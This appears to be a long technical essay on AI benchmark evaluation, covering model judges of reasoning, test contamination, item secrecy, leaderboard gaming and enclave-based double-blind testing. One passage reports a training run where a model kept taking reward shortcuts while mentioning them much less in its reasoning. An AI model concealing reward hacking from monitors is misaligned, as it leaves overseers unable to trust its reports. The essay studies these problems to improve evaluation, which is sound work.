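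Newer judges do better but still make a surprising number of mistakes on simple problems. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and broke the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, deleted a fact from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Claude Fable 5 was the best of nine models, recognising 83.4% of these solutions as flawed. GPT-5 recognised only 51.6%. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves.

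Judges' ability to solve the problem themselves may be part of the trouble. Many judges solved the problem, found that the solution had the same answer, and then overlooked or explained away the bad steps. In open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal signals produced by a right final answer with those from a wrong one. The judges' verdicts often flipped, even though the reasoning was the same. A derivation check has to catch bad reasoning in solutions with right answers, but a right answer makes the judge less likely to notice the bad reasoning.

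People recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions they were shown, though these all came from the easier GSM8K problems. They did little better than chance when a step was missing, so some of the "errors" may reflect a disagreement about how much a solution can leave out. One circular solution contains, amid invented jargon, the claim that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave its reasoning full marks. Sun and colleagues count those marks as a failure because the solution never derives the 20, but a teacher might well give it some credit.

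Kong and colleagues tested judges on 888 proofs in university-level mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 96.4% of the valid proofs but caught only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting caught 73.3% of the invalid proofs but rejected 21.1% of the valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict about small omissions. When a verdict counted only if the judge gave sound reasons for it, GPT-5.5 caught 55.1% of the invalid proofs. The team chose proofs that were hard to judge, so these rates are probably worse than an evaluator would see on ordinary work.

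The models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones. This is a problem when testing the strongest model available, because no stronger model exists to grade its proofs.

### Improving a model judge

A marking scheme helps a lot. Without any extra material, OpenAI's o3 gave Ma and colleagues' solutions an average of 0.92 points too many out of 7. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, its average bias was close to zero, but its typical error was still 0.98 points because it marked some solutions too high and others too low. Taking the median of five runs reduced the typical error only to 0.93 points.

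Gonzalez and colleagues found that stricter marking schemes made almost no difference. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' result, because *QEDBench* compared one scheme with another, and GPT-5.2 Pro always had one. Having a scheme seems to matter more than adding rules to it.

Kong and colleagues trained a judge model on about 2,000 proofs marked by experts. It grades each proof eight times and passes it only if all eight grades are favourable. On 94 proofs held out of training, it passed 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. It may do worse on unfamiliar problems, because its training data included other proofs of the benchmark's problems.

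The eight readings catch fewer invalid proofs than independent readings would. Before the unanimity rule, the judge passed 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. If the readings were independent, the rule would cut those rates to 19% (0.814⁸) and almost zero. The actual rates fell only to 79.4% and 15.0%. The judge evidently makes much the same mistakes each time it reads a proof, so repeated marking can't replace a check by someone else.

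### What a lenient judge does to the score

Let d be the share of items a model solves with a sound derivation, and u the share where it gets the right answer without one. The answer-only score is S = d + u. If a judge passes sound derivations with probability t and unsound ones with probability f, the reasoning-checked score is

R = td + fu

Suppose Model A has d = 0.50 and u = 0.20, perhaps because it has memorised many answers, and Model B has d = 0.55 and u = 0.05. B is better at the task, but A has the higher answer-only score. The table applies the pass rates that Kong and colleagues measured to these two imaginary models.

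| Judge | Sound work passed (t) | Unsound work passed (f) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer only) | 100% | 100% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 44.8% | 44.7% |
| Trained judge, eight readings | 79.4% | 15.0% | 42.7% | 44.4% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, A's unsound answers still add 12.4 points to its score, and A stays ahead of B. With GPT-5.5, the two score almost the same. The trained judge ranks them correctly but cuts B's lead from 5 points to less than 2. In this example, a judge ranks the models correctly only if it is at least three times as likely to pass sound work as unsound work.

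An evaluator who has measured t and f against experts can correct for them:

d = (R − fS)/(t − f)

For Model A and Claude Opus 4.8, this gives (0.606 − 0.621 × 0.70)/(0.964 − 0.621) = 0.50, the true value. The correction magnifies errors, though, because dividing by 0.343 turns a 2-point error in R into an error of almost 6 points in d. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' work. If one model writes more persuasive bad proofs than the other, each model needs its own expert sample.

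### When the derivation is recited or hidden

A model can memorise a derivation as well as an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues contaminated models by training them on full solutions to the MATH problems. If such a model copied a solution word for word, a grader would have to give it full marks. Grading the reasoning therefore works best when only the answers have leaked.

The evidence on whether leaked solutions inflate proof scores is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that models' proofs scored lower on problems published after the models' training cutoffs, even when experts marked them. Leaked solutions could explain this, but the newer problems may also have been harder. Gonzalez and colleagues searched the web for solutions to their problems. Experts passed 70.4% of proofs where the search found a solution and 69.3% where it didn't. Gonzalez and colleagues take this as evidence that the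 models were reasoning rather than remembering, but that conclusion is too strong. Even if all the proofs were independent, the 1.1-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way. The problems also came from textbooks and university exams, so a model could have trained on solutions that the search missed.

Changing the numbers in a question makes it easier to catch a model reciting a memorized derivation, because the old numbers tend to appear in its working. Evaluators can therefore learn more by grading the reasoning on new or altered questions than on published ones.

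A model may also write a sound derivation to explain an answer it already had, since models can often answer memorised questions without any written reasoning (the basis of the zero-CoT probe). The grader of the elastic rope problem could see the shortcut because the model wrote that it was recalling a known fact. If it had written only the justification, the solution would have looked more like a derivation.

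Training can make such admissions rarer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small experimental run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its written reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

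If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would mention 80 of them, down from 89, and leave 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Someone who counted only the mentioned ones would conclude that the model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts.

The run was small, and its shortcuts were for earning reward in training rather than passing a benchmark. But if scores based on checking a model's reasoning became important, developers would have a reason to train models to write traces that satisfy the judge, which could have the same effect.

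Developers can also withhold traces altogether. For closed models, Sun and colleagues could analyse only the summaries that developers provide, and a summary can omit any mention of remembering the answer. Marking a separate written solution avoids the need for a trace. It tests whether the model can justify its answer, which is enough for a benchmark of proof-writing, but it provides little evidence about where the answer came from.

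### Letting a program check the proof

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, responds to *QEDBench* by arguing that mathematical proofs don't need a judge. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a program can check every step without leniency or influence from a familiar answer. Several model judges can make the same mistake, as all seven did with the circular proof in algebra. Lean would have rejected that proof because the missing step would have to be proved.

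Miranda thinks the only job left for a judge is to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which Lean can't check. For example, a mistyped condition could make a theorem apply only to whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is technically true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A less obvious mistake could make a hard problem easy without making it absurd.

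This division of labour would save a lot of expert time. Experts spent about 44 minutes marking each attempt in *QEDBench*, and every new model adds another 272 attempts. With formal statements, they would have to check 272 statements once. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for university-level mathematics. Each item pairs a problem in ordinary language with a formal statement, and a model passes if Lean accepts its proof. The best model in the March 2026 results solved 33.5%.

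Gonzalez and colleagues chose ordinary proofs because writing formal versions takes a lot of work, and Miranda agrees that translating the statement is the bottleneck. A formal benchmark also tests a somewhat different skill. A model may be able to write a correct proof in ordinary prose but not in Lean, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor mathematical reasoning. Many subjects, including most of the chemistry and physics that Ren and colleagues tested, have no practical equivalent of a formal proof, so evaluators in those subjects will still need a judge to grade the reasoning.

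Lean's check also doesn't show whether a model worked out a proof or copied it from its training data, so formal benchmarks need unseen items as much as any others. Ravi and colleagues keep their items private.

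## Keeping the items secret from the developer

Evaluators have several ways to stop developers from getting the items, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Who can still see the items | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker text (a canary string) in every file | Everyone | A developer that doesn't filter for the marker, or a copy without it |
| Encrypted file | Anyone with the password | One person reposting the decrypted text |
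| Published questions, unpublished answers | Everyone can see the questions | Someone working out the answers |
| Scoring server | Everyone who takes the test can see the questions | Scores detailed enough to give away the answers |
| Unpublished set, run under no-logging and no-training terms | The evaluator, and the developer's servers during the test | A broken promise or a break-in |

A canary string is a long, unique code that developers can search for to drop any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022, and other benchmarks copied it. But developers are free to ignore the string. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, so they must have trained on documents containing it. Those documents may have been articles about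 the benchmark rather than the benchmark itself.

The post also reports that Google chooses to search for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary string. The post describes this as weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers it stronger because it also catches copies without the string. The commenter would personally use both, which makes sense because a search for question text can miss a paraphrase that still carries the string.

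Encrypting a benchmark file keeps web crawlers out, but benchmark makers often publish the password so that other researchers can use the file. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) points out that a password can't guarantee that no other copies are on the web. A password also does little to stop an agent that can search the web and run commands during the test.

Some benchmark makers publish the questions but keep the answers secret. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants the test data without the labels and scores the predictions they send back. This is weaker protection for a language-model benchmark, because a developer can pay experts or use a strong model to answer the questions, then train on those answers.

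A scoring server automates the same arrangement. *DEP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which the server sends out the questions, the tester returns the model's outputs, and the answers and marking code never leave the server. The team had adapted more than 60 benchmarks by February 2026. The design protects only the answers, although the team describes it as effectively preventing contamination. If the server returns a mark for each item, three attempts are enough to work out the answer to any question with four options.

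The strongest option is to publish none of the items. If a model's parameters are public, the evaluator can run it on their own computers, and the developer won't see the items unless the evaluator has already shared them. This happened with the private mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded and had access to.

### Why testing a closed model gives the items away

A closed model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. The evaluator sends each item through an API, the interface that other programs use to reach the model. The server needs the text in readable form for the model to answer, so encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers but not the developer, who can store every prompt. Five hundred difficult questions from one account are also easy to recognise as a test.

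The developer doesn't automatically get the reference answers, but an evaluator can easily send those too by using a model judge. A request to the judge usually includes the reference answer or marking scheme, so if the judge is also a closed model, its developer receives this along with the question. An evaluator with a private set should therefore use a judge that runs locally.

Rajore and colleagues cite a survey which found that 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked benchmark data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers used services that didn't rule out training on their prompts. The survey put the total at 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. It estimated how much data OpenAI could have trained on, but didn't show whether OpenAI did so.

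Evaluators can negotiate better terms. A no-training clause forbids the developer to train on the prompts but may let it keep them. A no-logging clause, often sold as "zero data retention", forbids it to keep them after the model has answered. Evaluators usually can't check whether a developer complies with either clause. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that existing arrangements for outside testing protect the developer's secrets much better than the evaluator's.

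Such promises have failed in practice. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how a team at the security firm Dragos sent two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained bait, such as a password or access key that existed nowhere else, and the team watched for anyone using it. They found break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts, and services that ignored zero-retention settings. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, none of the three providers had known about the attackers. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, removed three of them and took 125 endpoints (individual model services) off its zero-retention list.

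These failures involved companies that host or resell access to models, so they aren't evidence that the leading developers break their own terms. But they are a good reason to send a private test directly to the developer rather than through an intermediary. The bait also can't detect a company that quietly trains on the prompts, because it works only when someone tries a stolen password.

Evaluators could add a few unscored decoy items about invented facts, such as the founder of a town that doesn't exist, and include the invented answers in the prompts. If a later model can name the founder, the prompts have leaked, but failing to name him doesn't rule out a leak, since a model can train on a text without memorising it. The evaluator has to take the developer's word that it hasn't trained on the prompts, unless the test runs in hardware that hides each side's data from the other.

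### What repeated scores give away

A developer that can take a test many times can raise its score without learning anything about the subject. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less. The person reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question. The combined answers will score about 64% on this test, although the person would still get about 50% on new questions.

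Language model developers are more likely to benefit from choosing among versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on the same 500 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. The highest of 27 independent results is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. If the developer publishes only the best score, it can expect to report about 74%, a gain of 4 points from luck alone.

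The real gain would be smaller, because variants of one model tend to solve and miss the same items. If a test happens to suit one of them, it probably suits the others too, which leaves less variation to choose from. If ρ is the correlation between two variants' results on the same item, the expected gain is roughly

gain = 2.0 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the gain falls to about 2 points. If all the variants solve exactly the same items, the gain is zero.

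The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. The site let a few developers do this and publish only the score they preferred. The team found no private variants from academic labs.

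To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more each way, so the gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. The gap between the different versions may partly reflect a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the result for the identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the models.

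Developers receive visitors' prompts through their APIs, so testing more private variants also gave them more prompts. The team's own share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, the team increased the proportion of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This is contamination by the distributional route, since the model trained on the same kind of prompt as the test. The team recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to about three private variants at a time.

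Blum and Hardt's Ladder method limits what a participant can learn from each score. The server compares the score of each new submission with the participant's best published score. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the server rounds it and publishes it. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Someone trying the random-answer trick would get the same reply to almost every submission, so they wouldn't know which sets of answers to reverse.

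Suppose a participant makes k submissions to a test with n items. With the Ladder, the largest error in the published best score grows at most in proportion to the cube root of (log k)/n. When a server publishes every score, as Kaggle roughly did, the error can grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the possible error by 10 without the Ladder, but multiplies the Ladder's bound by only about 1.26. These figures are for the worst case. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the leaderboard barely changed, because entrants had done little overfitting.

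The Ladder doesn't solve the problem of the 27 variants. If the first variant scores 70% and the server's margin is 3 points, the server will still publish a lucky 74% and hide a real improvement of 2 points. The method also depends on identifying which submissions come from the same participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. A developer that tests each variant under a separate name would get around much of the protection.

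A simpler remedy is to let the developer choose a variant by its score on one set of items and then publish that variant's score on another. Luck on the first set gives the variant no advantage on the second. Kaggle similarly ranks final entries on data that it leaves out of the public leaderboard.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If secrecy kept a benchmark useful for longer, private benchmarks should be slower to saturate, meaning that the best models' scores become too close to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for this in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they compared the gap between the first and fifth highest scores, Δ, with the standard error of that gap:

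index = exp(−(Δ/SE)²)

The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 if the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, although the trend with age was modest and not statistically significant on its own.

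Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on private test sets as a long-term defence against saturation. That is sensible advice, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out that secrecy halves a benchmark's chance of saturating. If secrecy cut that chance from 50% to 25%, at least two in a group of four would still saturate about 26% of the time.

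The count of 29 also depends on an unusual standard error, which the team calculated as if a benchmark of n items had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This gives MATH-500, on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, an index of 0.92. With the ordinary standard error, its index would be about 0.14, which counts as low saturation on the study's scale. When the team tried the ordinary version, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The comparison between public and private benchmarks is probably less sensitive to this choice than the count is.

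The study provides very little evidence for or against contamination. The best models can score close together on a private benchmark because they have all learned to do the task, in which case the scores are correct, or because they have similar abilities. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to avoid contamination, had an index of 0.99 even though the top scores were only about 79%. A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated, if it reaches one developer and raises that developer's score above the rest.

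So secrecy may well prevent inflated scores even if it doesn't keep a test difficult. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a familiar format, even without seeing the items. This would explain why private benchmarks don't last longer, but they acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. To find out whether secrecy prevents inflated scores, an evaluator would have to compare the same models on public and private items of the same kind.

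### Bad items and split sets

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find bad items. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken, but only after reviewers had examined its public items one by one. If those items had been private, other developers couldn't have found out why correct solutions were failing. Rajore and colleagues also see this as a central problem for private benchmarks, and want auditors to be able to check the items' quality.

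An evaluator can give a trusted auditor the whole set, or publish a random sample for anyone to check. If outsiders examine 50 random items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the items are bad. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 150 items. The evaluator then has to replace the published items, so a small benchmark can't support many such checks.

Many benchmarks compromise by dividing their items into public, semi-private and private parts. Anyone can inspect and practise on the public part. The evaluator doesn't publish the semi-private part but does send it to closed models through their APIs. The private part never goes to a server that a developer controls. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, is divided this way. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private part because of the risk of exposure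 through the API. Evaluators therefore often can't use the best-protected items to test the models that people most want to compare.

Splitting the items at random also provides a check for leaks. If a model solves 85% of 400 public items and 75% of 100 private ones, the gap is 10 points with a standard error of 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 private items, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The check would also miss a leak that raises scores on seen and unseen items alike, as in the experiment with Olmo 3 and MuSR.

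*MedPhysBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, combines several of these measures. It has an open development set and a secret test set of 1,200 items, and every item carries a canary string. A program generates the test items from a secret 32-byte key. To get a test score, a developer has to ask the benchmark's makers to run the model, and they publish only the overall results.

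The makers have also published hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file does. One hash covers the numbers and other details that define the test items, and others cover the software that words and grades them. If the makers later reveal the key, outsiders can regenerate the items and confirm that nobody swapped them after seeing a model's results. Secrecy usually makes a test's faults harder for outsiders to find, but this software is public, so they can still check how it words and grades questions without seeing the test set.

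Developers can use the same software to practise on the kinds of question in the test, so the key protects the particular items but not their patterns. Testing a closed model through its own API also sends all 1,200 questions to its developer, which makes the secret set semi-private in practice. The makers plan to generate a new test set with a new key if the items leak. Since a leak through an API might never be discovered, it would be safer to change the key after every round of closed-model tests and rerun the older models on the new items to keep the scores comparable.

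## Running the test in hardware that hides each side's secrets

A developer that agrees to a no-logging clause could still keep the test items it receives through its API. The evaluator could run the model on their own computers instead, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights (the model's parameters), which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

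Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. One way to solve it is to put the test items and the model weights together on a machine that neither side can look inside. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models) to offer one.

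### What each side checks before sending anything

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into every chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. To protect the data, the chip creates a separate key each time an enclave starts. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

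Memory encryption prevents the operator from reading data in the enclave, but the software inside can still read it. That software can copy the test items to a website as easily as it could outside an enclave. Each side therefore has to know what software is running before it sends anything.

The first step is measurement. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The firmware hashes the operating system, for example, and the operating system hashes the program that will run the test. A common method folds each new hash into a running value:

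mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(layer i))

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing a single character in one layer changes that layer's hash and every later value of m. The chip then signs the measurements to produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running.

A measurement means little to someone who doesn't know what it should be. Trask and colleagues propose reproducible builds, in which the makers of the software publish its source code and a build process that always produces an identical file. Anyone can then read the code, build it, and work out the expected measurement. If someone has substituted different software, one honest person can expose the switch by building the published code and reporting the mismatch. The lowest layers, such as the code inside the processor, are closed source, so users have to trust the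 chip maker for those, as they already do for issuing the certificates.

Before releasing the items, the evaluator checks three things:

- The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The attestation contains a random number that the evaluator has just sent, which shows that it isn't a recording of an old one.
- The measurements match the expected values.

The attestation also includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer runs the same checks before sending the weights.

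These checks cover only what the machine measured. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them severe, in an enclave system that handles WhatsApp users' data. In one of them, the system loaded configuration files after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used such a file to run malicious code while the attestation still looked normal.

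Trask and colleagues give a similar example, in which an administrator logs in remotely and changes the code after the enclave issues its attestation. A hash taken at startup can't reveal such a change. So they seem too optimistic when they suggest that if a model under test altered its own test software, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. That would work only if something kept measuring the software throughout the test.

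### The double-blind protocol

Trask and colleagues call their method double-blind evaluation. It uses PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, and works like this:

1. The developer publishes a mock interface, a fake version of the model that takes the same kinds of input. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
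3. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
4. The evaluator uploads the items and the test code. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two agreed should have it.
7. The enclave shuts down and its memory key disappears.

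The review in step 5 creates a new problem, because the code shows how a model is built, and a developer may want to keep that as secret as the weights. The protocol therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, and a program checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions do elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none can open a network connection. The evaluator can't tell what the hidden code computes but can be confident that it doesn't send the items anywhere.

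The result can also leak information. A score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal at most about 10 bits, far too little to reconstruct even one question. The model's full answers contain much more information, and a developer who received them could often guess the questions. Both sides therefore need to agree on exactly what leaves the enclave as well as what runs inside it.

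### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined first tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the model and data in this test were both public. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's private data. The enclave was an H100 machine on Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the attestation.

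With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent waiting for the files to transfer and the test to run. People spent the rest reviewing and approving, which was what the pilot was meant to study. Because the pilot used such a small model and only five questions, its timing can't be used to estimate how long a real benchmark would take.

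The secrecy was also incomplete by design. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. A developer who knows how a test prompts and marks a model can prepare for it without seeing the questions.

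### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model then more than a year old, though *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as "frontier class".

The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered hazards such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the test. The model processed the prompts in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud, inside a system called Confidential Space. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* says this system protects data even from the cloud provider and the customer who set up the project. AVERI's staff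 decrypted the model's answers and marked them by hand. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private prompts.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The project published no scores, so its main result is that the two sides' lawyers and engineers agreed to the evaluation. This has some value because Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

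They also admit three gaps, all of which weaken the claim that Google couldn't see the prompts:

- Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have been too much work. AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it called only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes a private signing key as an input, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it exactly.
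- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The first gap is probably the most serious. The approved list prevents hidden code from copying the prompts out of the enclave, but it didn't cover everything. The model server communicated through local channels that connect programs on the same machine, which would make an accidental leak less likely. However, the code that AVERI couldn't read could still have contained some other connection.

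The security consultancy CENSUS reviewed the type of Google machine the pilot used. It found that isolation and attestation worked as intended, but users can't get the source code for some of the firmware they are measuring. It also noted that relying on services run by the vendors means trusting more parties.

All three gaps matter more because the cloud provider in this pilot also owned the model. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude against them. That is reassuring when the cloud provider doesn't care about the data, but here the provider was the one company with a reason to want the prompts.

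The pilot still protects well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log that someone later uses for training. That would have required Google to get around its own safeguards, and there is no sign that it did. But an evaluator who wants protection against a dishonest developer should choose a cloud that the developer doesn't own, as the 2024 pilot did.

Model size is another limit. The pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between the chips in such a cluster could reveal details of the model.

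### What TEE.fail showed about physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called *TEE.fail*. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server to install a device that records traffic between the processor and its memory. Although the memory is encrypted, the researchers extracted secret keys from both Intel and AMD enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that some of the keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

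Anyone with a stolen attestation key can pass all three of the evaluator's checks by producing an attestation with a valid signature, the random number the evaluator sent, and the expected measurements. The evaluator would then send the items to an ordinary machine whose operator could read everything. Reproducible builds don't prevent this, because they establish only what the measurements should be, and the forger can look that up too. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use stolen keys against Nvidia's GPU enclaves to run an AI model with no protection while it appeared to be protected.

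Intel and AMD both issued advisories. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, AMD (2025) confirms the attack but plans no fix, because its enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks. That position is defensible for most customers, who worry mainly about hackers and other tenants on the same cloud. It is much harder to accept for a benchmark, because the person with physical access to the server may be the one the evaluator is trying to keep out.

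Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider who physically inspected an enclave's memory couldn't recover the data. Evaluators shouldn't rely on this claim, because TEE.fail extracted keys from technologies including Intel's TDX, which the Gemini pilot used.

A longer-term answer might be to seal the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting AI chips and all their memory in tamper-proof enclosures that would wipe their secrets, including the signing key, if someone tried to open them. They believe some version of this is feasible but needs a good deal of research first, especially if the enclosures have to resist governments.

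Another option is to run the test on several makes of enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, point out that this makes a score harder to forge but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the items. If each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three are broken, which would let someone forge matching scores, is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. In practice, the first figure is too low because the risks are not independent, as TEE.fail showed by breaking Intel's and AMD's enclaves with the same method.

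### Other ways to keep both secrets

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, a system that supports five designs, which differ in whom the two sides have to trust. In the two familiar designs, the evaluator either uses the developer's API or runs an open model locally. The third gives both the items and the weights to a trusted third party. The fourth uses an enclave, and the fifth uses secure multi-party computation.

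In secure multi-party computation, each side keeps its own data on its own machine. The two machines run the model together by exchanging messages that look random, and neither side learns anything except the result. The protection comes from mathematics, so neither side has to trust a chip maker. But both sides must know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions are secure only if both follow the protocol.

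Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use them in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to let a developer publish a benchmark score that anyone can check. These proofs don't hide the test items from the developer, which has to see them because it runs the model.

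The table compares TRUCE's five designs and zero-knowledge proofs. Rajore and colleagues timed ten 100-token samples with Llama 2 7B. The times below are their averages multiplied by 5,153, the number of items in the test set.

| Method | Are the items hidden from the developer? | Are the weights hidden from the evaluator? | Who or what has to be trusted | Time and data for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
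| Developer's API | No | Yes | The developer | – |
| Evaluator runs the model | Yes | No | The evaluator | – |
| Third party | Yes | Yes | The third party, which sees everything | 273 seconds, 26 GB |
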